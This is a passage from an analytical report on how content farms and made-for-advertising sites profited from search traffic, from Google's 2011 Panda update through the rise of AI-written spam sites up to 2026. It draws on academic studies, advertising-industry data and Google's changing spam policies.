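They then identified which sites existed mainly to show advertisements. They examined 363 of the 6,558 sites that had appeared for at least 20 different trending searches. Most of those they counted as made for advertising copied snippets from search engines, reworded other people's articles by machine, listed products automatically, or displayed other sites inside a frame surrounded by advertisements. They used this sample to train a program to classify the rest by their internal links, their links to other sites, and whether they showed advertisements. The program classified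 87.3% of test sites correctly, and they checked by hand the sites it labelled as made for advertising.

This left 629 made-for-advertising sites in the search results. One of them, eworldpost.com, appeared for 549 trending searches. The page the researchers pictured showed only eight words of the article among the advertisements. Almost a third of the sites belonged to a single group whose members linked to one another, much like the older link farms.

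Made-for-advertising sites did best where there was less competition. They appeared in the results for about 60% of search terms that peaked at under 1,000 searches a day, compared with 17% of those that peaked at over 100,000. They were also rarer in results for subjects where advertisers paid more per click, although their owners would have preferred to appear there. Moore and colleagues thought legitimate publishers might compete harder for those searches.

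The researchers couldn't see the sites' traffic, so they estimated it from rankings. For each four-hour period, the number of visits to a result was

visits = chance of a click at that rank × monthly searches × 4 / (30 × 24)

The formula's last term is four hours as a fraction of a month. Conference slides by Moore and colleagues give the example of the search "dream act 2010 status", which people made 72,600 times a month. Eworldpost.com ranked third for it on Google, which the formula converts into 44 visits in four hours. Adding up all the searches and sites gave 4,284,458 visits a month.

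To estimate income, they multiplied these visits by the average revenue from three types of advertising:

1.824 cents + 0.280 cents + 0.175 cents = 2.279 cents per visit

The first term is for pay-per-click advertisements, which appeared on sites with 94% of the visits. The researchers assumed that 2% of visitors clicked and that each click was worth 97 cents. The second term is for banners, which earned $5.29 per thousand views on sites with 53% of the visits. The third is for affiliate links, which pay when a visitor clicks through and buys something. These appeared on sites with 33% of the visits, and the researchers again assumed that 2% of visitors clicked, with each click earning an average of 26.5 cents. The total came to $97,637 a month, an average of $155 per site, although a few sites took most of it.

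Moore and colleagues called this an upper bound because it left out costs. Google typically kept 32% of advertising revenue, and the group of linked sites would have cost about $21,700 a month to host. But they expected more than 2% of visitors to click on pages so full of advertisements, so the true figure could be higher. The estimate also covered only trending searches. In *Fashion crimes*, a post about the study on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Moore described the total as a lower bound on what people could earn from manipulating search results in general.

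The researchers compared the seven months before Google's announcement with the period from 10 March to 24 April:

| Made-for-advertising sites | Before Panda | After Panda | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits from Google | 3.36 million | 1.79 million | −47% |
| Monthly visits from Yahoo and Bing | 1.30 million | 1.45 million | +11% |
| Total monthly visits | 4.67 million | 3.24 million | −31% |
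| Share of Google's top ten results | 3.1% | 0.47% | −85% |
| Share of Yahoo's top ten results | 2.0% | 0.56% | −72% |

Their estimate of the sites' monthly income fell from $106,000 to $74,000.

The drop in Yahoo's top ten is surprising, since Google's change had no direct effect there. Perhaps some owners gave up on their sites after losing Google's traffic, or perhaps Yahoo and Bing made changes of their own. If something else was reducing these sites everywhere, Google's 85% drop overstates Panda's effect. Visits from Google ended up about 52% lower than if they had followed Yahoo's trend, and the sites' share of Google's top results about 46% lower. Both figures suggest that Panda roughly halved these sites' presence on Google. The true effect would be larger if Panda also caused the decline on Yahoo.

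Visits from Google fell much less than the number of top results did, probably because the sites that survived appeared for more popular searches or ranked higher. The remaining visits could still be worth having for sites that spent almost nothing on writing.

The study also provides some evidence on Google's conflict of interest. Visits from Google to sites that carried its advertisements fell by 1.2 million a month, so Google gave up some income. But those sites lost 41% of their visits from Google, while sites that used only other advertising companies lost 93%. The researchers emphasised the absolute fall and thought Google had put search quality first. The percentages make that less certain, although the sites without Google's advertisements were a small group and may have differed in other ways.

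Moore and colleagues worried that site owners who earned less from advertising might turn to malware. They estimated that fake antivirus programs, which frighten people into paying to remove viruses they don't have, earned about $61,000 a month from trending searches. Only 49,000 visits produced this income, because 2.16% of visitors paid an average of $58. Moore was still fairly optimistic, since search engines had shown they were willing to fight malware too.

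The study doesn't measure what Panda did to farms like eHow. The hand inspection found a fifth group of sites, with poor articles on trending subjects that a person seemed to have written. The researchers left this group out because it would have produced too many false positives. The study also followed subjects that were popular for a few days, not the evergreen ones that Demand Media preferred. Its results cover pages made by software, which older filters already had some chance of catching.

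### What happened to Demand Media

The first version of Panda helped eHow. Demand Media's sites Livestrong and AnswerBag lost traffic, but eHow gained it as competing farms fell, according to SEO Book's *Why Was Demand Media Torched by Google?*, written in April 2011. When Google demotes most farms on a subject, any it misses move up in the results.

eHow lost traffic in April, when Google began using data on blocked sites. SEO Book suggested that eHow's better articles, attractive design and well-known partners had made it hard to demote without also hitting many decent sites, and that the block data solved this problem. The timing fits, but the explanation is a guess. Singhal's April announcement mentioned the new data without naming any site.

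SEO Book quoted figures from Hitwise, a firm that tracked web traffic, showing that 0.57% of people leaving Google in early January went next to a Demand Media site. By 16 April the figure had fallen 40%, to 0.34%. Demand Media's shares also lost roughly 40% of their value within a couple of weeks.

The business itself declined more slowly, and figures from the company's prospectus help explain why. Search engines had provided about 40% of the page views on the company's own sites, so losing 40% of the visitors from Google would have removed at most 16% of the total. eHow got 60% of its page views from Google, so it might have lost 24% of them. The eHow articles from 2008 had earned about 1.5 times their cost by mid-2010. With 24% fewer page views throughout, they would still have earned about 1.14 times their cost, not counting spending on servers and other infrastructure. The company also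 sold domain names, and that income didn't depend on how Google ranked articles.

By December 2013, Demand Media was worth about a quarter of its peak value of more than $2 billion, and had been through several rounds of layoffs that year. Murrell (2013), in *Demand Media and the Decline of the Content Farm*, took these details from an article in *Variety* and blamed the company's reliance on gaming Google's search engine. The share price had dropped within weeks of the Panda demotion, but the layoffs came two years later. Panda can't explain the company's whole decline, because Google kept changing its rankings during those years and investors were also valuing its domain business.

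Demand Media, later renamed Leaf Group, stayed on the stock market until Graham Holdings bought it in 2021. *Variety* had expected the company's articles business to be sold or taken private sooner.

### Other sites that lost traffic

Panda also hit publishers who weren't running content farms. Search Engine Watch (2011) reported that many affected sites had laid off staff, and that some of their owners depended on Google's traffic to pay their mortgages. It is hard to tell how many of these sites deserved to drop in the rankings. Singhal called the algorithm "very accurate" but gave no error rate in the announcement.

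Even an accurate program makes many mistakes when it classifies a large number of sites. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 sites are poor, and a program demotes 90% of the poor sites and 2% of the good ones. It demotes 90 poor sites and 18 good ones, so a sixth of the demoted sites are good.

Matt Cutts accepted that there would be mistakes. "Any change will have some losses, but hopefully a lot more wins", he told WNYC Studios in the week of the update. The interviewer, Bob Garfield, said Google's market share left the online world at its mercy without due process, and asked how site owners could make their case. Cutts said they could ask questions on a forum that Google's staff watched. Formal appeals, called reconsideration requests, were for sites that Google's staff had penalised by hand. Singhal confirmed in April that Google wouldn't make manual exceptions to Panda, though it would consider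 complaints when refining the algorithm.

Owners of demoted sites had to improve them without knowing what was wrong. Singhal advised removing weak pages, merging or improving them, or moving them to another domain. Because the score covered the whole site, fixing one page might achieve nothing, and a site with thousands of pages needed a lot of work before it could expect any improvement. Owners could also be fixing the wrong problem, since Google had made more than a dozen other ranking changes after Panda's launch and Singhal said that some sites wrongly blamed Panda for their losses. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Second Attempt At Panda Relief Advice* (2011), most webmasters were unhappy with his advice.

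Even a site that had improved might have to wait for Panda's next update, and until then its owner could not tell whether the improvements had been enough. Slawski wrote that Google at first updated Panda's data periodically, and said only in March 2013 that updates would become continuous.

Publishing Panda's signals would have helped content farms as well as honest site owners. In *How does Google think about search quality when it relies on subjective signals*, a Google speaker described Panda's target as content that was "not quite spam but almost spam". The speaker also acknowledged that people in any engineering organisation can be wrong, and said they should listen to outsiders.

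Some online shops lost traffic because they used the same generic product descriptions as many other shops. Poynter (2011) followed up an NPR report on one such shop, One Way Furniture on Long Island. To protect its ranking, the shop hired a freelancer to rewrite its descriptions with "more romance" for $1 each, and she was producing 20 an hour. Cutts had told NPR that Google wanted site owners to put more individual care into their content, including product descriptions.

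## Where cheap content went after Panda, 2011 to 2022

Panda cut the traffic Google sent to cheap pages, but it didn't make those pages more expensive to produce or lower what advertisers would pay for a visit. Publishers therefore had good reason to find visitors elsewhere, earn more from the visitors Google still sent, or put their pages on sites Google trusted. Displacement happens when cheap content moves to another channel, target or method after a search engine or an advertiser closes off the old one.

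The evidence that Panda pushed cheap content elsewhere is mostly circumstantial. Social networks and automated advertising would have grown without Panda, and some of the publishers who used them had never run a content farm. Demand Media failed to make the move. According to The Rebooting, a newsletter about the media business, it tried to go upmarket, could not overcome its reputation, and sold its remaining sites and closed. The newsletter also called the company an extreme version of what every publisher would end up doing. The method of choosing subjects by expected traffic remained in use after the company closed.

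### Clickbait and bought visitors

On a social network, an article reaches people who weren't searching for anything, so its headline has to make them want to read it. Clickbait headlines do this by promising something and holding back the detail. Clickbait also earned its money over a shorter period, because a shared story got most of its visits within days, whereas an eHow article earned money for years.

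Visitors from Facebook were also less attentive. At a dinner that The Rebooting held for publishing executives, one recalled that visits during the surge in Facebook traffic were very brief, which gave sites a reason to play video ads as soon as someone arrived. Facebook began demoting clickbait in 2014, partly by measuring how soon people came back after clicking a link. Publishers that had turned to Facebook to escape Google's ranking changes now depended on how Facebook ranked their links, and Facebook later sent publishers far less traffic.

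Other sites bought their visitors. A made-for-advertising site could pay for links on social networks or beneath other publishers' articles, then show each visitor enough advertisements to recover the price. AdExchanger's *Advertisers, Here’s One Weird Trick From The ANA* calls this advertising arbitrage. For such a site, the inequality becomes

visits × (revenue per visit − price of a visit) > cost of the page

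Google's ranking has dropped out of the formula, so a demotion like Panda can't touch the site.

The best figures on these sites come from the *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), published by the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body. The study examined programmatic advertising, in which software buys space on websites. It covered $123 million that 21 advertisers spent on 35 billion impressions (single showings of an advertisement). Made-for-advertising sites received 21% of the impressions and 15% of the money.

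Those figures imply that advertisers paid about $2.51 per thousand impressions on made-for-advertising sites and $3.78 elsewhere. Suppose a site keeps 73% of the lower price, which is roughly what sellers received in the ANA's 2025 data, and pays 3 cents for each visitor. It needs to show each visitor 17 advertisements to break even. This explains the slideshows that AdExchanger described, which sometimes had more advertising slots than words.

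Advertisers mostly didn't know they were paying for made-for-advertising sites. The average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, far more than anyone could check. The ANA found that buyers wanted the most impressions per dollar, and these sites suited that goal very well.

The ANA also estimated that advertisers worldwide were wasting $13 billion a year on such sites, by applying the 15% to a global market of $88 billion. But the 15% came from only 21 of the 67 companies that had volunteered, because the other 46 couldn't get their own data. The $13 billion is therefore little better than a guess, though the 15% is informative about those 21 advertisers.

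The ANA advised advertisers to buy only from lists of approved sites, because there were some 4,500 made-for-advertising sites and a list of banned ones would never be complete. It has since tracked the results every quarter. In ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2025), the median advertiser put 0.39% of its spending into these sites in the third quarter of 2025. The share was 0.4% to 0.6% throughout 2025 and rose to 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026, the latest figure available (ANA, 2026). The release for the second quarter of 2026 gave no separate figure.

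The fall from 15% to about 1% looks better than it is. The later data include connected television, which took 45.6% of spending in the third quarter of 2025 and has no cheap web pages. Most of the money also went through private marketplaces, where publishers invite selected advertisers to bid, so the advertisers usually know whose space they are buying. The companies involved had also joined a scheme for checking where their advertisements went, though only 21 of the 39 had managed to supply data by then. Still, these sites took only 0.7% of web and mobile spending. Advertisers who check can evidently avoid nearly all of them, but the data provide little information about advertisers who don't.

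The rise in early 2026 is also hard to interpret because the number of participating companies grew from 54 to 86 that quarter, and the newcomers may have been less careful. The ANA identified "AI slop" (worthless AI-generated content) as an emerging type of made-for-advertising site. Alliance for Audited Media's *What Advertisers and Publishers Should Know about the New Study* reports a separate estimate by the ANA and its partner TAG TrustNet that AI slop may receive as much as 2.4% of programmatic spending on the open web.

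### Product reviews

A publisher who still relied on Google for traffic could instead write for people who were about to buy something. If two in every hundred visitors to a page of headphone reviews buy a $100 pair, and the shop pays a 4% commission, the page earns 8 cents a visit. eHow's owner had earned about 1.2 cents a page view. Commissions like these could pay for better writing and more SEO, or make up for much less traffic per page.

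A writer can review headphones without trying them, using the manufacturer's description and other people's opinions. From 2021 on, Google changed how it ranked product reviews several times. In *Improving Product Review ranking, one year on* (2022), Google told reviewers who called a product the best to explain why and include first-hand evidence.

In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tested how well search engines were handling cheap content. They made 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" from product categories in two public lists. They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results, once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the queries over 200 million popular web pages on ChatNoir, a research search engine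 that matches words and uses none of the commercial engines' other signals.

They also classified the sites that appeared most often by hand. They called a site a "review farm" if it produced low-effort reviews in bulk alongside some superficial articles, and spam if it had only product lists that seemed machine-made.

| | Google (via Startpage) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
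| Result pages with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| *Among the most frequent sites:* | | | | |
| Authentic review sites | 2% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Magazines and newspapers | 31% | 23% | 27% | 7% |
| Review farms | 16% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Spam | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |

Only 2.35% of pages in the whole collection had affiliate links, compared with 18% of ChatNoir's results and 29% of Google's. Some of the gap is expected, because people who search for "best headphones" want reviews, and reviews often carry such links. Comparing Google with ChatNoir partly allows for this, and Google's share is still well above ChatNoir's, although ChatNoir also returned fewer reviews.

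Bevendorff and colleagues averaged each feature over all the pages at each position from 1 to 20 to see what distinguished high-ranking pages. Pages nearer the top had more headings and more affiliate links, about one more link for every five places. They were also longer, easier to read and more repetitive. Several features correlated almost perfectly with rank, but correlations between averages are much stronger than those between individual pages, and the researchers warned that their features couldn't predict where any one page would rank.

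The study treats the repetitive wording as a sign of low quality. One of its two measures of repetition, the number of different words divided by the total, falls as any text gets longer, and the higher-ranked pages were longer. Nobody in the study judged whether the reviews gave good advice, so the evidence that top-ranked reviews were worse is indirect.

### How long Google's updates worked

Google made eleven substantial ranking updates during the study. Spam sites often vanished from the results immediately or within two weeks of an update. Review farms often vanished too, but some came back. In Google's results, the number of affiliate links on the most heavily linked pages dropped sharply after September 2022, and again after the updates of February and April 2023, but rose slowly between updates. Bevendorff and colleagues called the effect of the updates noticeable but mostly short-lived,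 in this case a matter of months.

The researchers still concluded that Google's results had improved somewhat over the year. In the last two collections, the tendency for higher-ranked pages to have more affiliate links was only about a third as strong as before. The number of pages with the most affiliate links in Bing's results fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though the researchers couldn't tell whether Bing had acted or spammers had given up on sites that Google had demoted. Vocabulary kept getting more repetitive in all the engines' results.

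Google objected that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and didn't reflect the billions of other queries Google handles. Its spokesperson told Gizmodo (*You're Not Imagining It*) that the study itself had found Google improving and ahead of its competitors, and that third parties had measured other kinds of search and found Google much better than the rest. Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* added that the study ended before Google's reviews update of November 2023.

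Google is right about the study's scope. The researchers chose product reviews because they expected trouble there. They also had no data from before August 2022, so they couldn't say whether Google's results were worse than in 2012. But the objection doesn't affect the finding about displacement. Publishers put cheap content on the subjects where a visit is worth most, and those subjects would make up a smaller share of a sample of all queries.

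### Borrowing a trusted site's reputation

Magazines were the most common type of site to enter Google's most frequent results for the first time. Bevendorff and colleagues took this as a hint that a separate section of low-quality reviews was a lucrative way for magazines to support their other work. The two researchers who sorted the sites disagreed seven times over whether a site was a magazine or a review farm, and settled such cases in the site's favour.

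Some publishers let outsiders write the reviews. *It’s the worst quality results on Google I’ve seen* (Confino, 2024) describes trusted sites that leased space under their own domain name to other companies, which filled it with affiliate links. Lily Ray, an SEO consultant, called those companies "SEO parasites". Google's rules allowed the practice until 2024.

Panda had helped to make this worthwhile. Because it scored whole sites, a weak article could rank better on a respected magazine's domain, alongside the magazine's good work, than on a content farm full of other weak articles. Reputable publishers therefore had a ranking advantage they could rent out, and a few hundred poor reviews on a large site might barely lower its average.

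### Acting against whole campaigns

*Search + Seizure*, a study of counterfeit luxury goods by Wang, Der and colleagues, shows more directly what sellers do when someone shuts off their traffic. It studies sellers by campaign, meaning all the sites that one operator runs. Every day from November 2013 to July 2014, the researchers searched Google for 100 terms, such as "cheap louis vuitton", for each of 16 brands or product types and checked the top 100 results.

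The campaigns used "doorways", most of them hacked sites, which showed Google's crawler a page full of keywords and showed visitors a shop. The researchers found 27,000 doorways leading to 7,484 stores. They labelled 491 pages by hand and used them to train a program to recognise each operator's habits in the pages' code. The program linked more than half of the fraudulent results to 52 campaigns.

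The researchers estimated sales by starting orders and stopping before payment. Stores numbered their orders in sequence, so if two test orders a week apart were numbered 500 and 620, customers had started about 120 orders in between. Some of those customers would have backed out, so this is an upper limit on sales.

Demotion seems to have reduced a campaign's orders when it was thorough. One of the largest campaigns, KEY, lost most of its places in the top 100 in December 2013. Its orders slowed, and its stores later stopped processing them. Wang and colleagues couldn't be sure whether Google had demoted it or the operators had stopped trying. Another campaign, MOONKIS, had almost no results in the top ten for most of March 2014 but kept hundreds in the top 100, and its orders stayed high. Google also labelled some results as hacked, but only 2.5% of the fraudulent ones, and it took two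 to five weeks on average.

Brand owners could also go to court to seize the domain names of stores that infringed their trademarks, and they seized almost 40,000 domains in about two years. These seizures affected only 290 of the stores in the study, or 3.9%, and those stores had typically been in the search results for around two months by then. The operators kept spare domains ready and redirected traffic from 187 of the 290 seized stores to new ones, in 7 to 15 days on average and once within 24 hours. A new domain cost a few dollars, while seizing one through the courts cost 50 to 100 times as much. The researchers concluded that search engines and brand owners should act against a campaign's whole infrastructure at once.

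An operator who publishes lawful but worthless content on many sites can absorb the loss of a few, and if a search engine only partly demotes the sites, they still get enough traffic to carry on. But once the search engine has found some of the sites, it can use their shared templates to find the rest.

Trademark law can't be used against content farms, because a poor review of headphones doesn't infringe a trademark. Only search engines, social networks and advertisers can act against them. A content farm also shows the crawler and the reader the same page, so there is no cloaking to detect. But farms are probably easier to discourage. One counterfeit store in the study made about one sale for every 151 visits. At the study's typical prices, where a handbag cost $20 to make and sold for $250, the store earned up to $1.50 a visit, over a hundred times what eHow's owner earned from a page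 view. A farm that pays its writers can't survive on the few visits that would keep a counterfeiter in business. It also can't simply switch domains, because its ranking belongs to the site it has built up. Counterfeiters could switch stores because their doorway pages stayed in place and pointed to the new one.

### The helpful content system

Montti, an SEO writer, counted eight Google ranking updates in 2022, six of them aimed at spam, product reviews or unhelpful content. Google launched its helpful content system for searches in English that August and extended it to other languages in December.

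The system used a machine-learning model to estimate how much of a site's content was unhelpful, by which Google meant made to attract search traffic rather than to help readers. A site with a lot of unhelpful content received a site-wide signal, which had a stronger effect the more of it there was. Owners could remove the unhelpful pages, but the signal might take months to lift.

This second site-level measure closely resembles Panda, which Google had by then built into its main ranking system. Google probably added it because cheap content had improved. A typical review farm in 2022 had long, readable, well-organised pages that would pass many of the tests Google's engineers had devised in 2011. It is also hard to tell from a single page why someone wrote it. A guide to the best anvils is natural on a blacksmith's site, but on a site that also ranks alphabet toys and headphones, it suggests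 that the owner picks subjects by search traffic. Google can see that pattern only by looking at the whole site.

Bevendorff and colleagues found that the first helpful content update and the product reviews update of September 2022 together had the largest effect of any updates in their study, and removed several spam sites entirely. They collected no results between 24 August and 26 October, so they can't show how much each update contributed.

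Like Panda, the new signal worked poorly against rented space, because a poor review section is a small part of a large magazine's site. Both also demoted sites whose owners thought they had done nothing wrong. Nine months after a later round of updates, a site owner quoted by Search Engine Journal complained that none of the legitimate sites demoted in that round had recovered. That is one angry owner's count, but a site-level penalty that takes months to lift is much harder on someone with a single site than on an operator with dozens.

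## AI content farms and Google's rules against them, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three months after Google launched its helpful content system. Spam software had long been able to fill pages with incoherent text for almost nothing, but a readable article still needed a human writer, and Demand Media had paid its freelancers about $15 per article. A language model could write prose as readable as the freelancers' at close to the cost of spam software.

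### What a machine-written article costs

In March 2023 OpenAI began selling programmers access to the model behind ChatGPT for 0.2 cents per 1,000 tokens, the word fragments in the model's input and output. A 1,000-word article is roughly 1,300 tokens, so feeding in someone else's article of that length and getting a rewritten version back cost about half a cent. Later models of similar quality cost less.

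The other software is cheap too. AINP, an open-source plugin for the WordPress publishing system, uses a language model to rewrite news articles according to the site owner's instructions. The owner needs accounts with the services that supply the text and pictures, but most have free tiers. A reporter at 404 Media, a technology news site, ran an automatic news site called Prototype.Press and published dozens of articles in a week without writing any. The articles were short, in perfect English and, as far as the reporter could tell, accurate.

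Suppose a finished article costs 5 cents, enough for several drafts and a picture, and each visit earns one cent. One cent per visit is realistic. eHow's owner earned slightly more than that per page view, and at the prices in the advertisers' association's 2023 study, a made-for-advertising site would earn a cent from a visitor who saw five or six ads.

| | $15 article | 5-cent article |
|---|---|---|
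| Visits needed to break even | 1,500 | 5 |
| Visits the page must be able to attract if demotion removes 90% of them | 15,000 | 50 |
| Traffic Google must remove before a 3,000-visit page stops making a profit | 50% | 99.8% |

Panda roughly halved the presence of made-for-advertising sites in Google's results. A cut of that size would eliminate the profit on the $15 article in the last row, but the 5-cent article would still earn 300 times its cost.

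Cheap articles also make revenue forecasts unnecessary. Demand Media estimated an article's revenue before ordering it, because each bad guess cost $15. A publisher who pays 5 cents an article can cover every subject and then see which pages draw visitors.

Some costs stayed the same. If a domain costs $10 a year, that is as much as 200 articles, but it is a small expense for a publisher who puts thousands of articles on it. Getting into Google's index is harder, because Google doesn't index every page it finds. A new site with no incoming links may wait a long time for its first visitor.

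Reputation is the most expensive thing a content farm needs. A site earns it over years through links, returning readers and searches for its name, but a publisher in a hurry can buy an established site instead. If each visit earns one cent, a publisher who pays $50,000 for a site needs five million visits to recover the price, even if the articles are free. If Google demoted the whole site, the publisher would lose most of what the $50,000 bought.

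### Two early cases

Red Ventures owned CNET, a long-established technology site with an existing reputation. It published articles designed to rank for searches by people about to choose a financial product, and earned commissions when they clicked through. Search Engine Land's *Is AI-written content replacing cheap old content farms?* drew on an investigation by The Verge, which found that CNET began putting an AI byline on some of these articles, with titles like "What Is Zelle and How Does It Work?", in November 2022. A former employee told The Verge that Red Ventures had already been using an automatic writing tool called Wordsmith for at least a year and a half. Staff called it "Mortgotron" because it worked on mortgage stories.

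Barry Schwartz of Search Engine Land thought this sounded like the farms that Panda had demoted. He predicted that it wouldn't last, because Google's helpful content system targeted writing made for search engines. But CNET also had many articles by journalists, which would have weakened any site-wide signal against it.

The startup Causal used AI on a larger scale. In November 2023 a marketer, Jake Ward, publicly described what he called an "SEO heist". He had used AI to publish about 1,800 articles for Causal on the same topics as Exceljet, a site of spreadsheet tutorials. He took the topics from Exceljet's sitemap, which lists all the site's pages. Exceljet's owners had spent years finding out what spreadsheet users search for, and the sitemap revealed what they had learned.

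Ward claimed that the articles had brought Causal 3.6 million visits. At a cent each, those visits would be worth $36,000. The articles would have cost about $90 at 5 cents each, or $27,000 at Demand Media's rate of $15. In *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (2026), Rijo cites figures from the news site The Decoder that put Causal's traffic at about 610,000 visits in early October and 190,000 by mid-December, a loss of 69%. The figures don't show whether Google's staff penalised Causal after reading Ward's post or whether a routine ranking change had already reduced its traffic. If the remaining visits all went to the AI articles, each article still got about a hundred, or twenty times what it needed to break even at a cost of 5 cents.

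### NewsGuard's counts, and who paid for the advertising

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has kept the longest-running count of AI content farms. Its first search, in spring 2023, found 49 in seven languages (iTnews, *AI powering clickbait news sites*). The count then rose to 150 (MediaPost, *NewsGuard To Track AI-Generated Misinformation*) and later to 966 (The Decoder, *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages*). By March 2026, NewsGuard had counted 3,006 and was finding 300 to 500 new sites a month (NewsGuard, 2026).

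In 2023 NewsGuard's analysts looked for AI content farms by searching for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. This method mainly catches sites whose operators fail to delete a chatbot's error messages. By 2026 a detection program from Pangram Labs was picking out candidates for the analysts to check.

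The criteria vary too. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, requires strong evidence that nobody is properly overseeing what a site publishes, while NewsGuard's announcement of its new system omits that condition. The total had more than doubled in a year, an average of something over 125 new sites a month. The current rate is at least twice that, probably in part because the new program is finding older sites. NewsGuard also sells its list to advertisers, so it benefits if they think the problem is large. But the list includes only news and information sites that hide their use of AI, so it might omit a farm that publishes product reviews.

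NewsGuard linked 358 of the 3,006 sites to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation whose sites imitate local newspapers. Their owners want to spread false stories and don't need to break even, so losing advertising income wouldn't stop them.

Most of the others depend on programmatic advertising. MIT Technology Review's *Junk websites filled with AI-generated text are pulling in money* (2023) reported NewsGuard's finding that over 140 major brands were paying for advertisements on AI-written sites, probably without knowing it. Google served 90% of those advertisements, despite its rules against placing them on such pages. In October 2025 a site called News 24 published a false story that Coca-Cola had threatened to stop sponsoring the Super Bowl. Coca-Cola is not a Super Bowl sponsor. Advertisers on the page included Expedia, AT&T, Skechers and YouTube, which Google owns.

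Google therefore had the same conflict of interest as with eHow. But it had more power over these sites than over publishers that sell their own advertising, because it could cut off both the sites' visitors and their income.

### French AI sites in Google Discover

Google Discover is a feed of recommended articles in Google's app and on Android phones. Google picks the articles based on what each person has looked at before, so a publisher can reach people who haven't searched for anything. This favours the clickbait headlines that did well on Facebook.

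Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French technology site Next, began noticing unfamiliar news sites in early 2024 and found that their journalists didn't exist. His list has grown from 70 sites to almost 15,000:

| | AI news sites found | Operators found |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 70 | – |
| October 2024 | 250 | – |
| July 2025 | over 4,000 | 120 |
| December 2025 | 8,900 | over 200 |
| July 2026 | nearly 15,000 | under 300 |

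The figures up to July 2025 come from Waugh (2025), *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*, and the December figures come from a presentation by Krug and Manach (2025), *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA*. The latest count of sites comes from *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), a release by GESTE, a trade body for French online publishers. The latest count of operators comes from Jordaan (2026), *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*.

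The list grew partly because Manach was searching for more sites. Still, the average operator on it had about 33 sites in July 2025 and at least 50 in July 2026. Domains cost so little that these operators often move to a new one when someone exposes one of their sites.

Most of the operators are SEO specialists. Waugh reported that they earn money from AdSense advertisements or, as link farms did twenty years earlier, by selling links that raise other sites in Google's rankings. Some sold YouTube tutorials on how to "hack" Discover, which may explain why the business grew so fast in France. Many sites paraphrase or translate real journalism, while others invent stories, such as one that banknotes would disappear in France from October 2025.

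Manach told Waugh that a site that gets into Discover can hope to earn thousands of dollars a day, and that he believed at least two owners had become millionaires. Audience figures help show whether this is plausible. Krug works for Médiamétrie, which measures French media audiences and tracks what 20,000 panel members do online. In October 2025, AI sites that had been among Discover's top 1,000 reached 15.7 million people, about a quarter of the French population. On an average day they had 1.7 million visitors, who opened 4.4 million pages and spent 25 seconds on each, compared with 68 seconds a page on news sites in general.

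If each page view earned what Demand Media's did in 2010, the whole group would take in about $51,000 a day. Panel members had visited 186 of the sites that year, so the average site would earn around $280 a day. But seven eighths of the sites had fewer than 250,000 visitors a month, while one publisher reached 7.3 million people across its sites. So a few operators could earn thousands a day, as Manach said, and most would earn far less. Even $280 would pay for more than 5,000 articles at 5 cents each.

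### From how a page was made to why

For years Google's guidelines prohibited all automatically generated content. In April 2022 Google narrowed the rule to automatic content intended to manipulate rankings, but that same month Google's John Mueller told site owners that text from machine-learning tools was "still automatically generated content" and broke the guidelines. On 8 February 2023, a few weeks after The Verge's article on CNET, Google published guidance that contradicted Mueller's statement by allowing publishers to use AI, though not mainly to manipulate rankings.

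Google applied the same principle to news. 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* described sites that used AI to copy other outlets' stories and then appeared in Google News. Google replied that it doesn't focus on whether a person or an AI wrote an article.

On 5 March 2024 Google replaced its rule against automatically generated content with one against "scaled content abuse", its term for making many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether by AI, people or both. Elizabeth Tucker, a director of product management at Google, said the old rule suited cases where automation was clearly involved. Google could often no longer tell whether it was, because light editing by a person can disguise machine-written text.

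The old rule was also flawed because it targeted automation rather than purpose. Demand Media's freelancers could have written a thousand nearly identical articles about credit cards without breaking it. Yet a financial news service that used software to turn company accounts into accurate reports would have risked breaking it until the 2022 change.

Purpose is harder to prove than method, so Google looks for patterns. Rijo lists five examples from its policy page:

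- using generative AI to make many pages without adding value
- copying feeds, search results or other sites, including by translation or by swapping in synonyms
- stitching together passages from different pages
- spreading the output over several sites to hide how much there is
- publishing pages full of search terms that make little sense to a reader

A spammer in 2005 would have recognized four of the five. Google also tells its human raters to give a site the lowest rating if they look at several pages and find mass-produced content of no value, even when they can't tell how the publisher made it.

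Google has never said how many pages are too many. If it published a limit, farms would stay just below it. Without one, Google has a lot of freedom in choosing which sites to penalise, and publishers who use AI for honest purposes can't be sure they are safe. This matters more now than in 2011 because so many ordinary publishers use AI.

### Why reputation became the scarce input

Google announced policies the same day against two other ways of exploiting a site's existing reputation. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) describes expired domain abuse as buying a lapsed domain name and filling it with worthless content that ranks because of the previous owner's reputation. Google's example is a medical site's old domain that now hosts casino pages. Site reputation abuse means publishing third-party pages on a trusted site, without close oversight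 by its owner, so that they benefit from the site's ranking. SEO consultants had been complaining about this use of rented space. Google gave publishers two months to block such pages from search, and it still allowed sponsored articles meant for a site's regular readers.

These policies follow from the fall in the price of writing. When thousands of publishers can produce an adequate article on how to clean a sofa, the text no longer helps Google much to choose between them. Google has to rely more on signals about the site, such as links and how people use it. Earning those signals honestly takes years, which gives publishers a reason to buy, rent or fake them.

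In WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business*, Nebojša Vujinović explained that starting a website from scratch was a lot of work and that older, bigger sites came first in Google's results. So, before language models existed, he started buying established websites, such as those of restaurants that had closed. He later used AI as a cheap way to fill them.

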